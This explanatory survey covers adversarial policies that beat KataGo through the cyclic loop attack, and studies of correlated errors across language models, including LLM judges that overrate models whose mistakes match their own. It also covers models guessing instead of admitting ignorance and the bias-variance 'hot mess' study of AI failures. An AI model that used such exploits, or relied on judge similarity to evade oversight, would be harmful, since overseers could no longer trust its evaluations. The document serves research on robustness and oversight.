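Most of the well-known chess positions that engines misjudge were composed by players or came up in their games. In Go, researchers automated the search for weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program wins almost every game against KataGo when KataGo is set to play far better than any human, but it loses to human amateurs.

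Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same color that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills them all captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing the stones around it first.

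### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, so its opponent always had the same habits. Wang and colleagues instead froze KataGo and trained only the attacker:

1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays complete games against KataGo under the normal rules.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the numbers inside it.
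3. Training uses only the positions where it was the attacker's turn, so the attacker learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo's territory still contained the attacker's stones and so earned no points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

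Training a new attacker against the patched program took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo and produced a very different strategy, known as the cyclic attack. The attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a loop of stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop from the outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the entire loop, which usually decides the game. According to the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until a move or two before the capture, when it is far too late to save the stones.

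### More search helps only slowly

This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched version, it won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82 percent at one million and 72 percent at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

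KataGo's share of wins therefore rose from 2.7 to 28 percent as its search doubled about eleven times. By the Elo formula, each doubling added roughly 40 points. According to an estimate on KataGo's training website, a doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 points in games between KataGo networks. That estimate comes from much smaller searches, and the benefit probably shrinks as searches grow, but extra search still seems to help much less against the attacker than in ordinary play.

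The finished attacker also did well against a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier, weaker version. An attack that worked on that earliest version did not carry over well to the two later ones. Further training had made KataGo stronger overall but had also changed which attacks worked against it, so the weakness was not simply left over from an early stage.

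### A human learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

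Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so any wins suggest that the programs share KataGo's weakness. The attacker also kept predicting KataGo's replies, and those predictions were often wrong for these opponents. Humans, who could adapt, have used the attack to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

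### Defenses and new attacks

From December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games started from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94 percent of games even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after more training against the new network, the attacker won 47 percent of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing loops.

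*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks and other defenses. The table shows how often an attacker trained against each network beat it. The first two rows show the 2022 and 2023 networks that Wang and colleagues tested.

| KataGo network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defense | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
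| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |

The 2024 network lost more often than the 2023 networks, even though it had trained longer on loops. This doesn't prove that it was more vulnerable, because each row involves a different attacker, and a low figure may only mean that the attacker's training went badly.

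One attacker found a weakness, unrelated to loops, in how KataGo handles Go's ban on moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker set up positions in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones, as if KataGo could then take one back, when the ban made that recapture illegal. The attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

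Tseng and colleagues produced the network in the table's last row by alternately training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training an attacker to beat the improved KataGo. With at least a small amount of search, the final network beat every attacker it had trained against. It still often lost to new attackers, which used loops of different sizes and shapes. A human would defend against all these loops the same way, by capturing the group inside, but the network's defense against one kind of loop did not reliably work against others.

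This training also weakened the network's play. The original 2022 network beat the final defended network in 66 percent of games when both used 4,096 search visits, a difference of about 115 Elo.

### A transformer with the same weakness

All the programs known to have the weakness used convolutional networks, although for the closed-source ones this is only probable. Like Leela's older chess networks, these networks pass information from point to point, which might make large loops hard to recognize. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and training it from scratch by self-play.

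Searching 512 visits per move, the transformer lost 2.5 percent of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. After further training, the attacker won 78 percent, even though the transformer was searching 65,536 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the transformer plays at the level of top humans with half that much search. It also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information has a shorter distance to travel. Convolution therefore cannot fully explain the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

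The architecture can still affect how vulnerable a program is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 positions that already contained loops, the original attacker succeeded 70 percent of the time against the convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one. But the researchers did not retrain the attacker against the mixed network, and Tseng's transformer had also looked fairly safe until its attacker was retrained.

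Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds loops and exploits the way it misjudges them. But Ju and colleagues tested two networks trained on a million human games, and the convolutional one still did badly. That network was small, so it may have lost some games because it was weak overall. Even so, the result suggests that a program can misjudge loops without having learned by self-play, perhaps because loops are rare in human games too.

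KataGo's developer, David Wu, gives a similar explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is normally false, because the opponent can capture some of the stones around it and then fill it. This rule can fail when a group forms a loop, because the stones on either side of one eye may connect at another and protect each other. In Wu's example, the rule makes a safe group look dead, whereas the cyclic attack depends on the opposite mistake. Both mistakes come from applying a rule for ordinary groups to a loop, and training includes too few loops to correct them.

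Neither the ideal solution nor a program's particular design is much help in predicting this mistake. A perfect player would save the loop, and several programs with different networks all fail to. The best guide is that these programs all learned from games in which loops are rare, and that a simpler rule works in almost all other positions.

### Average strength and worst-case reliability

One could reply that these positions almost never arise in ordinary play. Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their work. A program can make terrible mistakes in very rare positions and still be the strongest player in the world by any normal measure.

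The reply is correct about average strength, which ratings measure. Suppose a program misjudges a loop in one ordinary game out of 10,000 and always loses that game. Fixing this would raise the program's rating by less than a tenth of an Elo point, far too little to notice in testing. Developers who care only about results in ordinary games would have little reason to fix it, as with fortresses in chess.

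Worst-case reliability depends on the most damaging opponent instead of the usual ones. Game theorists measure it by exploitability:

exploitability = (score of the best possible opponent against the program) − (score that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly).

Exploitability measures how badly a player does against the opponent best able to beat it, and perfect play has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can compute the exploitability of a program as complex as KataGo, but any successful attacker's results give a lower bound. An opponent that loses to amateurs beat KataGo nearly every time, so KataGo's exploitability is far above zero. One might have expected it to be close to zero, because KataGo learned through self-play and idealized forms of self-play provably approach zero exploitability.

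Tseng and colleagues propose a standard close to Arbital's idea of efficiency. They call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where an ordinarily skilled human could take over and consistently do much better on purpose. None of the programs they attacked met this standard, because an amateur who took over in time could capture the group inside the loop. KataGo was therefore not efficient relative to amateurs in these positions, although it was far better than they were at Go overall.

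### KataGo in 2026

In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Loops can vary in size, number of liberties, kinds of eyes and how they interact with nearby groups, and training cannot cover every combination. Humans often understand the idea after a few examples. The interview is adapted from a podcast that may have been recorded earlier, since the host describes the original research as only a year or two old.

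KataGo added a large new network to its training run in April 2026 and released a transformer-based network that summer. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but does not mention loops. The May 2024 network appears to be the latest one with published results against a newly trained attacker, so it is unknown how well the current networks would resist one. Tseng's experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers would be enough to protect them.

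*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026) reports that Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said humans can now beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known the trick. He did not demonstrate it against a current program.

A match the month before shows how strong KataGo remains in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against it with a two-stone handicap in his favor. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) estimates that this head start is worth about 17 points. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the next two. The headline of PC Gamer's report calls him the first human to win a series against an advanced Go engine.

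Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had given an earlier version of KataGo nine handicap stones and won. Anyone predicting the winner from the players' strength alone would have been wrong. Even the modest claim that a more capable agent's success is predictable therefore holds only if its opponent doesn't know its blind spots.

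## How often different language models give the same answers and make the same mistakes

Several Go programs built by different teams misjudge loops in the same way. Language models also share many mistakes with one another. Researchers can count these on a much larger scale because public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered the same exam questions.

Most of these exams are multiple-choice, with one correct option per question. Overall agreement is therefore even weaker evidence that two models work alike than it is in chess, where several moves may be equally good. Two perfect models would agree on every question, and two models that are each right 90 percent of the time must agree on at least 80 percent, however differently they work.

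Models that answer a question correctly all give the same answer, so researchers also measure how similar models are when they are wrong. This measure, called error agreement, is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. If models picked wrong options at random, they would agree one time in three on questions with four options and one time in nine on questions with ten.

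### Hundreds of models on the same questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models on two leaderboards make the same mistakes. One leaderboard comes from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, which anyone can download and modify. The other, Helm, comes from Stanford and includes closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both draw on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on subjects from law to astronomy.

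| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Error agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Average error agreement | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The two averages are closer after adjusting for the random rate. Error agreement was 34 percent of the way from that rate to complete agreement on Hugging Face and 40 percent of the way on Helm.

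Some pairs agreed far more than this. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. A chess programmer who saw two programs agree this closely would suspect copying, but Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between these two models.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The models' errors were strongly correlated here too, but this result is harder to interpret because each model's error is its rating minus a human's. A mistake by the human therefore appears in every model's error and makes the models look more alike than they are.

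### What predicts shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues then used regression, which fits a formula to data, to find out which pairs of models agree most. For Hugging Face, leaving out the terms for the models' size and generation, the formula is roughly

error agreement = 0.398 + 0.066 (if same company) + 0.076 (if same architecture) + 0.014a₁ + 0.013a₂ + 0.023a₁a₂.

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations above the average. Two models of average accuracy that share neither an architecture nor a company should have an error agreement of about 0.40. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to 0.45. Sharing an architecture adds about 0.08, and sharing a company adds about 0.07.

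On Helm, accuracy matters more and a shared company matters less. The formula there gives 0.52 for two models one standard deviation below average, 0.60 for two average models and 0.74 for two models one standard deviation above. Coming from the same company adds only 0.02. (Helm does not consistently list architectures, because many of its models are closed.)

Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of a few base models, so two models with the same architecture have often inherited the same training as well. The regression can't separate these two factors, so similar mistakes that appear to come from shared architecture may come from shared training instead.

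The effect of accuracy is also less certain on Hugging Face than on Helm. By the Hugging Face formula, two models one standard deviation below average agree almost as often as two average ones. Kim and colleagues also tried a broader measure, which counts all questions that at least one of the models got wrong. On Hugging Face, the formula for that measure predicts nearly the same agreement for two weak models as for two equally strong ones. The pattern may therefore arise partly because models of similar accuracy resemble each other, whether that accuracy is high or low. On Helm, stronger pairs agree more by either measure.

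### Correcting for accuracy

Error agreement ignores whether two models fail on the same questions in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes this into account:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

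Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right 0.8 · 0.8 = 64 percent of the time. They would both be wrong 4 percent of the time, and a third of those wrong answers would match, so expected agreement is about 65.3 percent. If the two models give the same answer on 85 questions, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. Two models that are each 92 percent accurate could also agree on 85 questions, but expected agreement at that accuracy is already about 84.9 percent, so their similarity would be only about 0.01.

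Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using MMLU questions and a second set of difficult tasks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects. Comparing models of similar accuracy avoids one of the problems with the regression. But the two studies are not independent, since both took answers from the same leaderboard.

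The full version of the measure uses the probability that a model assigns to each option, not just its first choice. As a result, even two identical models can have a similarity of zero. For example, if both always give the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.52. If better models put more of their probability on one option, similarity could rise for that reason alone. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with alternative measures, so greater confidence is unlikely to fully explain them.

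In a preliminary check, Goel and colleagues concluded that switching from transformers to designs like Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. Transformers compare each word with the words before it, whereas Mamba keeps a running summary of the text as it reads. Similarly, replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer did not remove its weakness to loops in Go. The trend toward similar mistakes was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which get extra training in following requests. This suggests that training matters at least as much as architecture.

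### Tempting wrong answers

Much of this agreement has a simpler explanation. Exam writers often include a wrong option that looks right. A weak model may choose among the wrong options almost at random, while a better one can rule out the obviously wrong options and is left with the plausible one. Two good models would then make the same mistake even if they had nothing in common except their ability.

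Tempting wrong answers could account for the whole gap between the observed averages and the random rate. Suppose that, when models get a Helm question wrong, 75 percent choose one tempting option, and 15 and 10 percent choose the other two. When two unrelated models were both wrong, they would then give the same answer 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 60 percent of the time, the average Kim and colleagues found. On questions with ten options, one option that attracted about 64 percent of the wrong answers would produce the Hugging Face average.

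Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and that more accurate models may prefer them. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is not a major cause of the trend they observed. But a question can be hard without having a tempting wrong option, so this check does not rule out the possibility that Kim and colleagues raise.

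Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake, and better models will do so more often. On those questions, a rise in shared "errors" would mean that the models are converging on ideal behavior.

Models that share a company or architecture agree more than equally accurate models that share neither. Tempting answer options cannot easily explain this difference, because they should affect both kinds of pair equally. So some shared mistakes come from how the models were built or trained, and these are quirks in the sense used here. They seem to add 2 to 8 percentage points to error agreement, much less than the total amount by which it exceeds the random rate.

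### Shared training data

Language models learn mostly from public text, and different companies collect much of the same text. If a false claim is common online, many models may learn it. Some developers also train their models on the output of other models, much as Stockfish learns from Leela's evaluations. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. That excludes similarities caused by one company reusing its own data, but not those caused by shared public text or by training on the output of another company's models.

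Shared data could also explain why agreement rises with accuracy. A larger or longer-trained model reproduces its training text more faithfully, including the mistakes in it. This is a conjecture, because neither study varied the training data. Researchers could test it directly by training several equally capable models on separate bodies of text and measuring how often they still made the same mistakes.

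When models choose the same wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the question is misleading or their shared training is responsible, because the wrong answers a model tends to choose depend partly on its training text. Comparing the models' answers with human exam results would help. If students who get a question wrong choose the same option as the models, the question is probably misleading. If the models agree on an option that few students choose, their shared training is the better explanation.

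### Do capable models represent the world in the same way?

Another proposal is that capable models make similar mistakes because they have learned similar internal representations. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes from an input, such as a word or a picture. Researchers count two networks' representations as similar if, across thousands of inputs, both networks place the same ones close together and the same ones far apart, even if the numbers themselves are completely different. For example, both might place "cat" close to "dog" and far from "bridge".

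Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, because they are all learning about the same world. According to Goel and colleagues' summary of the evidence, image models' representations were converging with each other and becoming aligned with those of language models. The alignment between image and language models is more surprising, since the two learn from different data.

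Kim and colleagues cite two later findings that they think may help explain the correlated errors. Jha and colleagues (2025) showed that one model's embeddings, its representations of text, can be translated into another's. Wolfram and Schein (2025) found that language models with different architectures have similar internal activity at similar depths in the network.

The link is plausible, but neither study of errors tested it, because both looked only at models' answers. The objection about training data also applies to the findings on language models. Two models could have similar representations because they were trained on the same text, not because there is only one good way to represent the world.

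Even if models' representations converged completely, the models could still behave differently, just as two agents with the same knowledge can choose differently under the theorem by Richens and colleagues.

### Converging on the wrong answer

Two models that increasingly choose the same wrong answer are becoming more alike without getting closer to ideal behavior. Error agreement cannot be measured between two perfect models, because they make no errors to compare.

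Errors can become rarer and more alike at the same time. Suppose two weak models both fail on the same 300 of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer on half of them, so they share 150 mistakes. Two stronger models might both fail on only 60 questions but give the same wrong answer on three-quarters of them, so they share 45. The stronger models are closer to the ideal, but when both fail, one model's wrong answer is a better predictor of the other's than it was for the weak models.

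Such a forecast works only for someone who already knows that both models are wrong. Nobody else can tell a shared mistake from a shared correct answer. This is a problem when developers use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on questions without answer options. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own.

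### How often leading models guess

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier and made them choose an option. In ordinary use, a model can also say it does not know, and in fall 2026 the leading models differed greatly in how often they did.

The evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions without answer options, on subjects including law, health and software, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

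wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, when it fails to answer a question correctly. The rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gives 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

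These differences do not simply follow capability. In November, Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59 on the firm's index of overall intelligence, yet Opus guessed more than four times as often. The exact rates depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on the previous version of the test, Argon's rate was 15 percent and that of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, was 51 percent. On the new version, the rates were 4 and 50 percent, so the gap was large both times.

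A model that gives fewer wrong answers doesn't necessarily know more. Out of every 100 questions, Argon got about 48 right and 2 wrong, and Carbon got 58 right and 5 wrong. Opus 5.5 had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 48, which implies about 65 right and 17 wrong. Which record is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Architecture, training or objective

The ideal response to a question is the right answer, but when a model is unsure, whether it should answer at all depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and no answer earns nothing. If a model assigns its answer a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p), so it should answer only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, it should always answer. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when it is more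 than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of nine points, only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

A hypothetical model is 60 percent sure of its answers to 40 questions and 20 percent sure of its answers to another 60, and it is right at those rates. If wrong answers lose no points, it answers all 100 questions, gets 36 right and has a guessing rate of 100 percent. If each wrong answer loses one point, it answers only the first 40 and gets 24 right and 16 wrong. Its guessing rate is then 21 percent, because it answered 16 of the 76 questions it didn't get right. If each wrong answer loses nine points, it answers none, and its guessing rate is zero. The model has the same knowledge and behaves ideally in all three cases.

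Leading models could differ this much just because their developers trained them toward different objectives. Many tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a developer who trains for high scores on them will tend to produce a model that guesses. The Artificial Analysis index gives some credit for a low guessing rate, but only half as much as for accuracy.

Differences between models from the same company also suggest that training or objectives matter more than basic design. OpenAI's rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Google's rate was 38 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (The Decoder). The companies have not published these models' designs in detail, so changes in architecture may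 have contributed. But a developer can make a model answer more cautiously without changing its architecture, by rewarding "I don't know" answers during training.

Some of the changes look like a move to a stricter threshold for answering. Argon answered 5 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro did on the older version of the test, which is consistent with withholding some answers that would have been right. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, however, accuracy rose by 4 points while guessing fell. A stricter threshold can only lower accuracy, so GPT-6 Astra must also have had more knowledge or been better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

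A model may therefore guess often because its training rewarded an attempt at every question, which makes guessing the right choice under that scoring. Or it may be overconfident and give answers that it would withhold if it judged its own knowledge correctly, which is an error by any standard. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling each model the penalty for a wrong answer and varying that penalty. A model that judges its knowledge well should guess less as the penalty rises, and two such models with the same knowledge should answer the same questions.

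## Whether a model's errors become systematic or erratic as it grows

A model can also fail erratically, giving a different wrong answer each time someone repeats a question. Its behavior then follows neither the ideal solution nor a stable quirk, and its past mistakes are little help in predicting the next one. Chess engines are slightly erratic because of timing noise. Language models are much more erratic because they normally choose their words partly at random. If errors become more erratic as models improve, forecasters might be able to predict how often an advanced AI would fail, but not what it would do when it failed.

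### Bias and variance

Suppose two models each answer a question ten times and give the correct answer, A, four times. In the other six attempts, model X always answers B, while model Y answers B, C and D twice each. The models are equally accurate, but X's errors are more systematic.

To measure the difference, we can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the squared distance from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 2 for any wrong choice. It has two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and that average:

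error = bias² + variance.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (A, B, C, D) | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Average error | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Variance / error | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last row shows error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its average answer is exactly right. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

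### A survey about hot messes

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Volunteers listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and organizations. Five researchers ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single, consistent set of goals explained their behavior. Among living creatures, among organizations and among AI models, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

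Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and acknowledged that clever agents may seem incoherent just because people do not understand their plans. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. The survey measured opinions, so it is weak evidence about how AI models fail.

### Longer reasoning, more erratic errors

Sohl-Dickstein then helped test the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included exam questions from MMLU and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

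The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. They also varied the example questions that came before each exam question, so the variance for the exams includes sensitivity to irrelevant context.

Across all the tasks, errors became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have caused this. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were considerably more erratic.

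*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can justify more. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. This fits the software tasks less well, because they showed the same pattern without a list of options.

By contrast, raising the limit on a model's reasoning improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning therefore does not always make errors more erratic. When a model reasons for unusually long without being told to, its reasoning may have gone wrong.

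### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors also became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

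The difference came mainly from variance, which shrank much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones as the models grew. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed broadly the same pattern, except that Llama 3's errors did not become more erratic on the hardest MMLU questions. In their blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

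Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend on easy questions. If the key is wrong and a model gives the right answer every time, the method counts the result as pure bias. Such questions would make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors disappeared. Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the key contained no mistakes.

### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

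The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was shaped like a bowl in four dimensions, much steeper in some directions than in others. The optimizer produced 20,000 example paths by repeatedly taking a fixed-length step downhill. Each transformer learned to predict the next step from the current position. It then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions.

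The transformers had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Larger ones finished closer to the bottom of the bowl, but error-incoherence rose with size because bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

These errors were deterministic, however. Each transformer always chose its most likely prediction, so it would take the same path every time from the same starting point. The variance must have come from differences between starting points. Errors can therefore count as incoherent here even though anyone with a copy of the model could have predicted them by running it.

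In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the small transformers failed because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. He therefore thinks the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems that might have the wrong goal. One of the researchers replied that trends measured in toy systems have often held for far larger models. This is true of trends in total error, but there is much less evidence that it is true of trends in the split between bias and variance.

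### Averaging several attempts

Erratic errors are easier to correct than systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. For model Y in the example above, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.16.

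A model with purely erratic errors that acts on a single attempt is not efficient, in Arbital's sense, relative to an observer who knows that its attempts vary. The observer cannot predict the direction of the model's next mistake, but can think of a better strategy, which is to combine several attempts. Combining attempts is often impractical in the real world because many actions cannot be undone.

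### A larger share of a smaller error

Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But a model can have high error-incoherence, meaning that a large share of its error comes from variance, and still rarely fail. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but this does not reassure him about its goals.

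Error-incoherence can even rise because a model has improved. If a model always answers B when it is wrong on a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. When its accuracy rises from 40 to 90 percent, its error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.9, although its total error falls from 1.2 to 0.2 and its variance from 0.48 to 0.18. The model has not become erratic in the ordinary sense, because every mistake is still a B. The mistakes count as variance because they are now exceptions to its usual answer.

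This effect may explain some of the trend on the hardest questions, where larger models improved fastest. It is a poor explanation for the link with reasoning length, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest.

In replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers agreed that the term "incoherence" was confusing, and they revised the paper to say "error-incoherence". They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They still think RobertM's imaginary model would be safer than one with mostly systematic errors, because any wrong goals it pursued would differ from one attempt to the next.

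A more basic limitation is that bias is defined only relative to a known target. An open-ended goal such as running a company well has no equivalent of an exam's answer key. The target used in training can also be wrong. Hägele and colleagues believe this was not a significant problem in their tasks. They worry that where it is significant, it would become the main source of error, because greater capability would reduce the other sources but not this one. A very capable model would then fail systematically, by doing what its developers had mistakenly trained it to do.

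### Evidence from newer agents

The experiments date from summer 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced those tested. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times per task. If a model succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

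Consistency remained low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This fits the view that capability alone does not make behavior stable. However, a model that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure may favor weak models. It also does not show whether two attempts failed in the same way.

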